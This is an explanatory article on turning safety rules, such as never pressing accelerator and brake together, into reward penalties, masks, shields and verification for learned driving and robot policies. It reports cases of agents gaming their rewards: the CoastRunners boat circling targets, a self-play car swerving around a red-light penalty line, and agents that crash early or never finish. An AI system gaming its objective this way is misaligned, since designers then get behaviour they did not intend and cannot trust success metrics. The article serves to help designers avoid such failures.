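# Encoding safety rules as penalties in learned robot policies

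## Learned policies, rewards and the two-pedal rule

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Nobody programs that behaviour line by line, so a rule such as "never press accelerator and brake together" constrains the robot only if the training or the machine itself enforces it. A designer can add a penalty, which is an amount subtracted from the reward each time the robot breaks the rule. The designer can also make the forbidden action unavailable, or try to prove mathematically that the finished controller never chooses it. Another option is to write no rule and hope that a well-trained robot drives sensibly anyway.

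### How training turns reward into behaviour

A robot's *policy* is the function that determines what it does, usually a neural network. At each step the policy takes in an *observation*, such as a set of sensor readings, and outputs an *action*, such as a motor command. The world changes in response, and the training program computes a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The learner, called the *agent*, has to find out by trial and error how to act so that these rewards add up to as much as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) defines reinforcement learning in roughly this way. Unless the designer adds some other mechanism, the reward has to express everything they want from the robot.

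In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 3, to reach a target without a map. Its policy takes nine numbers as input: seven distance readings from a lidar (a laser range sensor), plus the target's distance and direction. It passes these through two layers of 32 artificial neurons and outputs one of three actions: move forward, turn left 30 degrees or turn right 30 degrees. The robot earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for a collision, and either event ends the attempt. At every other step it earns three times the distance it has just moved closer to the target, minus 0.001. Both deductions are penalties, but only the one for collisions concerns safety; the one at each step discourages dawdling. The trained policies reached the target in about 95 per cent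 of attempts.

Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and G_t is the return from that step onwards. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The return is 0.99^15, or about 0.86, if it gets there in 15 steps, and about 0.84 if it takes 17. The quicker route has the higher return, although the reward contains no term for speed. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward would count. Because the world is partly random, the *optimal*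 policy is the one with the highest average return.

At the start of training, the network's weights are usually random, so the robot behaves more or less randomly. The learning algorithm lets the policy act, records what happens, and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a higher return more likely. It repeats this many times. One widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far a single update can move the policy, which makes training steadier. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes PPO as the dominant choice in driving research among methods that learn without a model of the world.

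An agent that only repeated the best action it had found so far would miss better ones, so training includes deliberate *exploration*. For a robot with continuous controls, this can be as simple as adding random noise to the commands. *Learning to Drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Braghin and Wang, 2020) did this with a simulated Volkswagen Beetle. The pedal signal ranged only from −1 to 1, but the variance of the noise started at 3, so in early attempts the noise affected the pedals more than the network's output did. The variance fell to zero after about fifty attempts.

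Robots mostly learn in simulators. One reason is that trial and error on real hardware is often inefficient, unsafe or both, as Tang and colleagues note. A simulator offers unlimited experience and harmless failures, and it can run much faster than real time. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes because thousands of simulated copies practised in parallel. However, no simulator matches reality exactly. Real motors respond with delays, real feet slip, and real camera images do not resemble simulated ones. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies friction, mass, delays and other properties of the simulator from one attempt to the next. The policy then has to cope with a range of conditions that, with luck, includes those of the real world.

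*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid running policy trained in simulation with randomised friction, body mass and motor behaviour, then used on a 1.8-metre-tall robot without further real-world training. The network outputs target angles for 17 joints fifty times a second. The robot ran a timed 100 metres at an average of 7.14 metres per second, so the network made about 700 decisions during the run. No human checks decisions at that rate, so any rule about them has to hold without supervision.

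### The two-pedal rule

Suppose a driving policy outputs two pedal commands at each step, *u* for the accelerator and *v* for the brake, each ranging from 0 (released) to 1 (fully pressed). The two-pedal rule forbids any action in which *u* and *v* are both above zero, which is equivalent to requiring *uv* = 0 at every step.

Some driving agents output separate brake and throttle commands. The agent in *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) controls each with a real number between 0 and 1. CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research, takes steering, throttle and brake as separate inputs, as *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) explains. Other designs keep the policy from commanding both pedals at once. The agent in the 2021 paper chooses a target speed and leaves the pedals to a conventional controller. Huang, Braghin and Wang merged the two pedals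 into one signal, negative for braking and positive for accelerating, on the grounds that nobody presses both at once in real life. A policy with a single merged signal cannot break the two-pedal rule, so the rule matters only when the two commands are separate.

Pressing both pedals in a car sets the engine against the brakes. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), a rule on trapped accelerator pedals proposed by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a "tug-of-war" in which normal braking no longer slows the car as the driver expects, and long, light braking overheats the brakes until they lose force. In most cars, an open throttle also weakens the vacuum that assists the brake pedal, so the driver may have to press many times harder than usual.

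Drivers sometimes press both pedals on purpose, contrary to what Huang, Braghin and Wang assumed. NHTSA mentions drivers who use both feet at very low speed, for instance to position a trailer, and it saw no particular safety issue there. The two-pedal rule is thus stricter than road safety requires. It is useful as a running example because two numbers determine whether an action complies. It is also more demanding than it looks. If all possible pedal commands form a square, with *u* along one side and *v* along the other, the permitted commands are only the two edges where one pedal is at zero. A policy that picked a point in the square at random would break the rule almost every time.

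### Rules about actions, situations and sequences

The two-pedal rule is an *action-level rule*, meaning that the current action alone determines whether the robot has broken it, regardless of sensor readings or history. The policy can always comply by setting either pedal to zero.

"Do not collide", by contrast, is a *state-level rule*, because it forbids a situation that the robot ends up in. The decisive mistake may come well before the impact. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it first brakes 15 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall however it brakes, and a filter that inspects each command separately would find nothing wrong with the last one. To prevent collisions, a designer needs some knowledge of how actions affect later states. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and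 colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction. If some action always avoids a violation, restricting the robot's choice of actions guarantees that none occurs. Otherwise one has to know, or learn, which actions lead to a violation later.

Discounting widens the gap between the two kinds of rule. A penalty for pressing both pedals applies at full weight in the same step that the policy presses them. But if a robot makes fifty decisions a second and a bad one leads to a collision two seconds later, the collision is 100 steps away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the collision penalty counts for only about 37 per cent of its nominal size when the policy makes the decision.

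A *sequence rule* concerns a pattern of actions over several steps. Corsi and colleagues noticed that their Turtlebot sometimes turned back and forth on the spot, wasting time and energy. A left or right turn is acceptable on its own, but not immediately after a turn the other way. Quint and colleagues used a similar rule against what they call dithering. Its simplest form forbids the pattern left, right, left, right and its mirror image. Enforcing a sequence rule requires a record of recent actions, because the latest action alone does not show whether the rule has been broken.

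### Three senses of formal exclusion

A designer may want a guarantee that the robot never breaks the rule, rather than just a high probability that it won't. *Formally excluding* a behaviour can mean three different guarantees, each with its own technique.

If the penalty for pressing both pedals is larger than anything the policy could gain by doing so, every optimal policy, meaning one that achieves the highest possible return, obeys the rule. The size above which this holds is the *threshold penalty*. The guarantee is mathematical, but it covers only optimal policies, and training may well not produce one. A Turtlebot that fails in one attempt out of twenty is presumably not running an optimal policy. A trained network can therefore still break the rule even when the penalty is above the threshold.

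Masks and shields are meant to ensure that a violation is *never executed*. An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving agent in CARLA that trains with such masks, using a version of PPO built for them. A *shield* checks the action after the policy chooses it. In the version that Quint and colleagues built, the program tests whether the preferred action would complete a forbidden pattern and, if so, tries the policy's next-best actions in order until it finds a permitted one. Carmakers apply much the same idea to human drivers, with electronics that let the brake override the accelerator. The guarantee covers what reaches the motors or the pedals, but only while the filter is in place and working. The network may still propose *u* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.4 indefinitely,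 with the shield correcting it each time.

*Verification* tries to prove that the trained network never commits the violation. As Corsi and colleagues explain, a verification program takes the trained network, a description of the relevant inputs, and a description of the unwanted output. For the two-pedal rule, the unwanted output would be *u* and *v* both above zero. The program then searches for an input that produces it. If it finds one, the designer has a counterexample, a specific situation in which this network presses both pedals. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the description, whereas ordinary testing covers only the situations that someone thought to try. But verification doesn't repair a faulty network, and a proof about one network doesn't apply to the next, even if the only difference is another hour of training.

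The techniques also differ in when they act. Quint and colleagues point out that restrictions on the robot's actions can operate during training, deployment or both, whereas a penalty in the reward operates only during training. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights, so the reward has no function once the weights are fixed. The sprinting humanoid, for example, ran its exported network without the reward calculation. A robot that kept learning after deployment would be an exception, since its training would not have ended. Otherwise, a penalty can influence behaviour on the road only through its earlier effect on the weights. If the network still outputs *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.2 in some situation, and no shield stands between the network and the pedals, the car will press both pedals, however large the penalty was in the simulator.

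## What a policy learns when the rule is left unwritten

A designer who writes no rule against pressing the accelerator and brake together is relying on training to remove the behaviour, which it sometimes does. Training makes an action rare if it yields a lower return than the alternatives in situations the policy meets while learning. Pressing both pedals may therefore survive if it doesn't affect the return in those situations, and it becomes more frequent if it raises the return, regardless of its effect on a real car's brakes.

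### How return sorts actions

PPO and related algorithms work with the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better or worse the action turns out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q(s,a) is the average return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average return from s when the policy acts as it currently does. Each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two actions that lead to the same rewards and the same later situations have the same advantage, so the return gives no basis for choosing between them. Which one the policy learns then depends on the random initial weights, the exploration noise and how the network generalises from other situations. Another training run with a different random seed might produce a policy that takes the other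 action.

The algorithm also has to estimate advantages from noisy samples, so a tiny reduction in reward may have little effect for a long time, even if it would in theory be enough to rule the action out.

### Two pedals, three outcomes

Suppose that in a simulator the full accelerator accelerates the car at 4 metres per second squared, the full brake slows it at 8, and the two effects add. With the accelerator at *u* and the brake at *v*, the car's acceleration is then 4*u* − 8*v*.

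On an empty road, pressing the accelerator and brake together lowers a reward for speed. The full accelerator alone gives an acceleration of 4, but adding a tenth of the brake cuts it to 3.2. Training therefore pushes *v* towards zero, and the policy learns to follow the rule without being given it. *Formula RL* (2021) describes a simulated racing agent that learned to press the throttle with the brake fully released, and vice versa. This is only weak evidence that the behaviour emerges from the reward alone, because the agent trained with an exploration scheme designed for the brake.

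In traffic, the best acceleration may be gentle, say 1.6. The policy can produce it with *u* = 0.4 and *v* = 0, with 0.6 and 0.1, or with 1 and 0.3. Every command on the line *u* = 0.4 + 2*v* gives the same motion, but only the one with the brake fully released obeys the rule. If the reward depends only on how the car moves, all of these commands have the same return, so whether the policy obeys the rule is a matter of chance. The same policy could learn to use one pedal at a time on open roads and still press both at once in a queue.

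In a real car, the last of these commands burns more fuel than the others and heats the brakes, which is the danger that NHTSA described. But if a simulator leaves out fuel and brake temperature, the policy is not penalized for either. Modelling brake temperature would not help if the simulated car never drove long enough for the brakes to overheat. A designer could break the tie by penalizing fuel use, and the policy might then learn to use the pedals separately without an explicit rule, but the pressure to do so would be only as strong as the fuel penalty.

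Some racing drivers press the brake and accelerator together because it makes them faster. Driver61's *How to Left Foot Brake*, a guide for track drivers, advises against doing this much, but suggests it can work better than lifting off the accelerator in some corners that are almost flat out. Professional racers interviewed for *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024) described braking slightly while accelerating at the apex, the innermost point of a corner, to keep the car from becoming unloaded. In a turbocharged car, this also keeps the turbo pressure up.

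A learning agent could find such techniques too. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) describes a simulated front-wheel-drive racing car with separate throttle and brake commands. The agent is rewarded for speed along the track and penalized for hitting the boundary or leaving the track. The paper mentions, as a possibility and not a measured result, that the agent may learn to control the brake balance, the split of braking force between front and rear wheels, by applying the two pedals individually. This would probably work because the engine drives only the front wheels, so applying some throttle while braking cancels part of the front braking without changing the rear. If the trick does shorten laps, training will reinforce it, and a designer who wanted the two-pedal rule would get a policy that breaks it.

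Whether using the throttle and brake together helps depends on the car and the simulator. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the best human strategies in that game did not use them together. The paper therefore merges the two pedals into one signal, with little expected loss. A designer can seldom be sure in advance which of these cases applies, and one policy may meet all of them in a single drive.

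### The case for a simple reward

There are good reasons not to write a rule for everything. Good driving involves a great many habits, and a designer who tries to reward each one separately will get some of them wrong. The developers of highway-env, a collection of simple traffic simulations, set out their approach in the Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of its documentation. They deliberately avoid specifying things like a safe following distance and expect adequate behaviour to emerge from a reward that is as simple as possible. In most of their environments, the reward has two terms:

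$$R(s,a) = a\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - b \cdot \text{collision}$$

In this formula, *v* is the car's speed, not the brake command, and the coefficients *a* and *b* set the weights of speed and collisions. The formula doesn't include distance, but the developers argue that keeping a distance is still optimal because the car in front could brake at any time.

The argument is sound, but it requires both a large enough collision penalty and traffic that makes collisions a real possibility. Let g be the return that a policy gains by following closely, p the probability that close following ends in a crash, and C the return that the policy loses in a crash, including the rewards that the car would have earned afterwards. Training favours the longer gap if pC is greater than g. Tailgating can therefore be worthwhile if the collision penalty is too small, or if the cars ahead never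 brake hard in the simulator, because p is then close to zero and even a huge C has little effect.

The Farama Foundation rescales even this simple reward so that it is never negative. If the agent lost reward at every step, it might do better by crashing early, which would end the episode and the losses.

This approach suits the two-pedal rule less well than the following-distance rule. The reward already penalises the crashes that tailgating causes, but it may not measure any effect of pressing both pedals at once.

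### Self-play agents and their penalties

The most impressive evidence for emergence comes from *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulation. The traffic improves as the policy does, and training requires no human driving data.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a network of only about 50,000 weights on 10,000 traffic scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and each simulated car had to reach the place where the recorded road user had ended up. The reward was 1 for reaching it, minus 0.75 for a collision and minus 0.75 for leaving the road, with no term for speed, following distance or giving way. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, the policy was tested in 10,000 new scenes. On average, 99.81 per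 cent of the cars in a scene reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. Many cars started right next to their goals, which improved these results a little. Without those cars, the rates were 99.40, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. The simulation also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, so it could not test any rule about them.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) worked at a much larger scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, they built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, in worlds with up to 150 road users. In a long test where the policy controlled every vehicle, with settings that favoured caution, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. In Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded Waymo scenes, its collision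 and off-road rates were both 0.43 per cent, compared with 0.61 and 0.32 per cent for the recorded human drives. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that their policy could have avoided only five.

They call the reward minimalistic, but it has nine terms, and most of these contain penalties:

| Penalty | When it applies | Weight during training |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
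| Off-road | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Discomfort | Acceleration above 3 m/s², or jerk (change in acceleration) above 5 m/s³ | 0 to 0.1 for each kind of excess |
| Red light | Crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Reversing | While moving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Time | While moving or accelerating | 0.000025 per second |

The remaining terms reward the car for reaching its waypoints and making progress, encourage it to stay centred in its lane, and penalise it for facing against the traffic. The cars also learned many behaviours that no term describes, such as merging in turn, turning left across oncoming traffic and taking another route around a blocked road. These behaviours help a car reach its goal and avoid crashes, and the reward covers both.

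Compliance with the traffic rules, however, depended on the penalties. During training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew most of the weights at random for each simulated driver and gave them to the network as inputs, so one network could produce both cautious and reckless driving. When they lowered the red-light weight, the policy became more likely to run red lights. They also limited red lights in training to ten seconds. With longer waits, discounting could have made running the light worth the penalty.

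Their training method could also overlook violations that carry only a small penalty. To save computing time, the program discarded about 80 per cent of samples, those whose estimated advantage was less than 1 per cent of a running maximum. This more than doubled the speed of training and seemed to produce better policies. But if a car had separate pedals and its only mistake in a step was a trace of wasted braking, the program would probably discard that step.

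Neither project could test the two-pedal rule, because both policies controlled speed through a single signed quantity.

### Rules that did not emerge

A later attempt to reproduce Apple's results shows the limits of emergence more clearly. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. They penalised collisions, hitting the road edge, crossing red lights and harsh acceleration, and rewarded progress and good lane position. They set no penalty at stop lines, mainly because their map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs.

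The policy learned some rules almost completely. In 128 staged turns that began in the wrong lane, the car failed to change lanes in time only once. The researchers also staged 63 encounters in which two cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. None of these ended in a collision, but in 59 per cent of them the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, contrary to the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, the yielding changed in only one case. The argument about neutral actions predicts this result. One car must yield to avoid the crash, but the return is much the same whichever car does so, and the policy therefore learned to yield without learning the right of way.

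Stop signs gave a similar result. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations in the CARLA simulator. In 62 per cent of them, no other vehicle required the car to stop. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous. The policy had learned roughly the part of the rule that prevents crashes. Stopping at an empty junction only delays the car, so no amount of further training on this reward should be expected to produce it.

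Apple's policy committed almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA, but it is hard to tell whether it learned this without an explicit penalty. The paper's main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, while its appendix mentions only red lights.

A written penalty did not always stop the policy from running red lights either. In the Tartu simulation, the line that triggered the penalty crossed only the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and continued through the red light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others came from a difference in how the two simulators define running a red light.

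The best-known case of this kind is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The points for targets had changed which policy was optimal, as DeepMind (2020) later explained, so more training would have made the agent better at circling.

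### What task success reveals

A high success rate limits only the violations that prevent success. When a collision ends the attempt, as it did for the Turtlebot, a policy that reaches its target 95 per cent of the time collides in at most 5 per cent of attempts. But the Turtlebot policies that succeeded this often still broke every rule that Corsi and colleagues checked.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave self-play agents a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They note that such an agent might learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, because the reward doesn't rule it out. Among recorded human traffic, the agents completed essentially 100 per cent of their routes but caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. They also drove very fast,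 squeezed through narrow gaps and kept shorter following distances than agents that had some human driving to imitate. The researchers attribute the speed to discounting. When they added a training term that kept the policy close to a model of just 30 minutes of human driving, the at-fault collision rate fell to 0.7 per cent. Imitation can thus supply habits that the reward omits, but it could teach the two-pedal rule only if the recordings included both pedals.

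Failures can also be more widespread than an average suggests. In the 2025 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, agents reached 99.81 per cent of their goals, but in about 9 per cent of scenes at least one car collided, left the road or failed to arrive. The success rate also depended on the kind of goal. In 13 scenes where every car had reached its original goal, the researchers moved the goals behind the cars, which was rare in training, and only 53.5 per cent of the cars then arrived.

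The success rate does not show whether a policy commits a neutral violation. If pressing both pedals at once does not change how the simulated car moves, a policy that does it at every step will arrive as often as one that never does. To detect the violation, the designer has to log *u* and *v* and count the steps in which both are above zero. If 10,000 independent test drives contain no such steps, the true share of drives with at least one is probably below 0.03 per cent, but only for drives like those in the test.

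## Turning a rule into a penalty

To log the steps in which both pedals are down, a designer needs a test that separates violations from permitted actions, and a penalty uses the same test. The penalty takes only a few lines of code, but the designer's choices in writing them affect what the policy learns.

### From a sentence to a test

The designer first has to decide which numbers represent the pedals. They could be the network's raw outputs, the commands that reach the simulator after the program has added exploration noise and limited them to between 0 and 1, or the positions of the simulated pedals. Raw outputs can differ from what the car receives, because a brake output of −0.3 becomes zero before it reaches the car. Pedal positions lag behind the commands. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues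 (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm and delayed its joint commands by up to 40 milliseconds to imitate real hardware. If a brake pedal responds more slowly than the accelerator, it may still be rising when the accelerator goes down, even though the policy commanded one pedal at a time. Whether the policy broke the rule would then depend on earlier commands as well as the current one. Using the commands that reach the simulator avoids both problems.

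The program should run the test once per decision. The agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) chooses an action 10 times a second, while the video game Gran Turismo 7 runs at 60 steps a second. Testing at every game step would penalize the policy six times for one decision. The racing simulator in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (Subosits, Lee and colleagues, 2024) runs at 2,000 steps a second for an agent that also decides 10 times a second, so testing at every step would penalize one decision 200 times. Even with one test per decision, a policy that decides 50 times a second receives five times the penalty for a second of overlap as one that decides 10 times a second. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the whole reward by the length of a step, which turns the weights into rates per second.

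The exact rule, *uv* = 0, permits only the two edges of the square of possible commands where at least one pedal is at zero. These edges meet at (0, 0), where the car coasts. A point halfway between two permitted commands can break the rule. For example, (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between full accelerator (1, 0) and full brake (0, 1). A network that blends speeding up and slowing down into an intermediate command therefore presses both pedals.

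The two edges have no area, which makes the exact rule hard to satisfy. Many networks use an output function whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so they can output a brake command of 0.001 but never exactly zero. A strict test would therefore flag every step. The usual remedy is to treat a pedal as released up to some tolerance, such as 0.02. A violation then means that both *u* and *v* are above 0.02, which is the same as the smaller of the two being above 0.02. The permitted commands now form an L-shaped strip that covers about 4 per cent of the square of possible commands. A tolerance on the product would work less well, because *uv* ≤ 0.02 would permit both pedals at 14 per cent.

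A policy trained with this tolerance may learn to keep the brake at 0.02 while accelerating. If the rule has to hold exactly in the car, software between the network and the pedals can replace every command of 0.02 or less with zero, so that any command that passes the test gives *uv* = 0.

The test and the penalty fit in three lines:

```python
overlap = min(u, v)
violation = overlap > 0.02
reward = task_reward - (k if violation else 0)
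```

Here `k` is the weight of the penalty. Its size matters a great deal, and so does the shape of the penalty, meaning how the penalty varies with the two commands.

### Three penalty shapes

The code above applies a fixed charge, which is the same for every violation. A designer could instead subtract *k* times the product of the two commands, or *k* times the smaller of the two. All three shapes charge *k* when both pedals are fully down, but they differ greatly for lighter overlap:

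| Penalty | *u* = 1, *v* = 1 | *u* = 0.1, *v* = 0.1 | *u* = 0.05, *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge above 0.02 | *k* | *k* | *k* |
| *k* · *uv* | *k* | 0.01*k* | 0.05*k* |
| *k* · min(*u*, *v*) | *k* | 0.1*k* | 0.05*k* |

Suppose that *k* is 1 and that pressing both pedals a tenth of the way raises the task reward by 0.02 per step, perhaps because it steadies a racing car in a corner. The policy then loses 0.98 per step under the fixed penalty and 0.08 under the minimum, but gains 0.01 under the product. If pressing the brake fully and the accelerator to 0.05 raises the task reward by 0.06, the policy gains under both graded penalties.

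The product has a further weakness when both commands are small. Let the policy press both pedals by the same amount *x*, and let the task reward rise by 0.1*x*. The net gain is then

$$0.1x - kx^2$$

which is largest at *x* = 0.05/*k*. With *k* = 1, the best policy presses both pedals to 5 per cent, and with *k* = 10 to half a per cent. A heavier weight shrinks the overlap but never removes it, because the charge falls faster than the gain as *x* approaches zero. With the minimum, the net gain is 0.1*x* − *kx*, which is negative for every *x* above zero once *k* exceeds 0.1.

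The fixed penalty has the opposite drawback, because unlike a graded penalty it does not reward small improvements. A policy that presses both pedals fully receives the same penalty as one that presses both to 3 per cent, so easing the brake from 1 to 0.1 does not reduce the penalty. Training then has to wait until exploration noise releases a pedal almost completely.

A designer can combine the two by setting the penalty for every violation to *k*(0.5 + 0.5 min(*u*, *v*)). Any overlap above the tolerance then incurs at least half of *k*, and the policy can still reduce the penalty by pressing less. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses this shape for collisions, with half of the penalty fixed and the other half growing with speed at impact. The collision penalty in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is a constant plus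 a term that grows with the square of the speed. Under a fixed collision penalty, a car that can no longer avoid a crash gains nothing by slowing down. The 2017 agent would even lose reward by slowing down, because its reward also penalizes braking.

Grading the penalty by severity suits collisions because a slower crash does less harm. The case for grading is weaker when the policy presses both pedals at once. Light overlap probably does less damage than heavy overlap at any given moment, although NHTSA warned that long, light braking can also overheat the brakes. But the two-pedal rule forbids light and heavy overlap equally, and only the fixed part of the penalty reflects that.

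### Combining the penalty with the task reward

Most designers subtract the penalty from the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the driving papers it covered add up their reward terms, sometimes with weights. The self-play agents of Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) keep driving after a collision, so one car can receive several penalties in an attempt. Subtraction makes the trade-off easy to calculate, because a violation lowers the reward by *k* whatever else happens in that step.

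However, subtraction lets other terms outweigh the rule. The 2024 review describes a case from earlier work by Knox and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle blocks a car's path. A human driver would wait, but an agent that loses a little reward for each step of waiting may crash instead. For example, a penalty of 0.01 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to 1 if the wait never ends, so the agent loses less reward from a collision that has a penalty of 0.8 and ends the attempt.

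The program can instead discard the task reward on a violating step and replace it with a fixed value. *Design of Reward Function on Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving* (Goto, Kizumi and Iwasaki, 2025) describes a racing reward of this kind that Lillicrap and colleagues used in 2015. The agent received −1 for hitting a wall and otherwise a reward equal to its speed along the track. The effect of a violation then depends on the task reward being replaced. Replacing a task reward of 20 with −1 lowers the reward by 21, while replacing a task reward of zero lowers it by only 1. If other penalties have already pushed the task reward down to −5, the violation raises the reward by 4, and a policy could learn to press both pedals to escape those penalties. To prevent this, the replacement value has to be lower than the worst possible task reward.

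Goto and colleagues score each aspect of driving between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores to get the reward for each step, so a high score in one aspect cannot make up for a very low score in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67, but their product is only 0.16. Each score follows one of six variants of a bell curve. Some peak at a target value, such as 110 km/h on a highway, while others stay at 1 up to a limit and then fall. After 120 million training steps, equivalent to 139 days of driving, the policy slowed before bends on a course it had not trained on. On a simulated highway, it pulled out to overtake about 30 metres behind a slower car, though its motion in the passing lane remained somewhat unstable. The researchers report no comparison with an agent trained on the sum of the scores.

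Their agent never had to obey the two-pedal rule, because it outputs an acceleration and a conventional controller works the pedals. But one of their six curves would fit the rule. It gives a score of 1 while the smaller pedal command is at most 0.02, and the score falls above that. A width parameter sets how quickly it falls. With a width of 0.01, the score is 0.53 when both pedals are at 0.1, so the policy loses almost half of its reward. At *u* = 0.05 and *v* = 1 the score is still 0.91, so light overlap again reduces it only slightly, because a bell curve is nearly flat at the top. A designer could avoid this with a score that drops straight to zero.

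Even a score of zero takes away only the reward the policy would otherwise have received. On Goto and colleagues' highway scale, a stationary car has a speed score of about 0.002. If a car has to wait in a queue, pressing both pedals therefore reduces its reward by at most 0.002 per step, whereas a subtracted penalty would still reduce it by the full *k*.

Multiplying the task reward by other factors can also produce behaviour that the task reward alone does not. *Control of rough terrain vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that an off-road vehicle rewarded for progress and heading learned to reach its target quickly, but not to drive safely or efficiently. The paper added factors between 0 and 1 for rolling sideways, speed, wheel slip and contact between the ground and the sides of the tyres. It found the last factor necessary to stop the vehicle from using its tyre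 walls for grip.

### Ending the episode

The program can also end the episode (the current attempt) as soon as the policy breaks the rule, so the policy loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. If it would have earned 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed end, it loses about 50, far more than most designers would subtract. But if the expected total reward from the remaining steps is negative, ending the episode helps the policy, so the highway-env developers keep their rewards from going negative.

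Rewards that are never negative create the reverse problem, as Goto and colleagues show. Suppose an agent next to its goal can either stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or reach the goal, earn 1.0 and end the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 and finishing is worth 1, so the agent learns never to finish. They correct this by dividing the final reward by 1 − γ, which makes reaching the goal worth 100.

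Time limits need separate handling because the learning algorithm would otherwise treat an episode that ran out of time like one that ended because of a mistake. *Formula RL* treats the last step before a time limit as an ordinary step and includes an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

Ending the episode works badly for violations that are common at the start of training. An untrained policy that picks pedal commands at random breaks the two-pedal rule in about 96 per cent of steps, even with the tolerance. If each violation ended the episode, most attempts would last a single step and the policy would have little chance to learn to drive. Collisions take longer to happen, so ending the episode suits them better. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a variant for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. It stops the car on the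 spot but keeps sending it observations, and the car becomes an obstacle for the others.

A gentler method, constraints as terminations, reduces the future reward instead of removing it. Each violation lowers the reward of the current step and all later ones by a fraction δ, as if the episode had ended with that probability. The lunar robot trained in this way. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues calculate δ for each limit as

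$$\delta = p_{\max} \cdot \frac{c}{c_{\max}}$$

where *c* is the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, *c*_max is a running estimate of the largest violation during training, and *p*_max is the highest permitted value of δ. If the robot exceeds several limits at once, only the largest δ counts. For soft limits, such as a walking speed of 0.25 metres per second, *p*_max rose from 5 to 25 per cent during training. For hard limits, such as falling over or touching something with any part except the feet, any violation removes all later reward.

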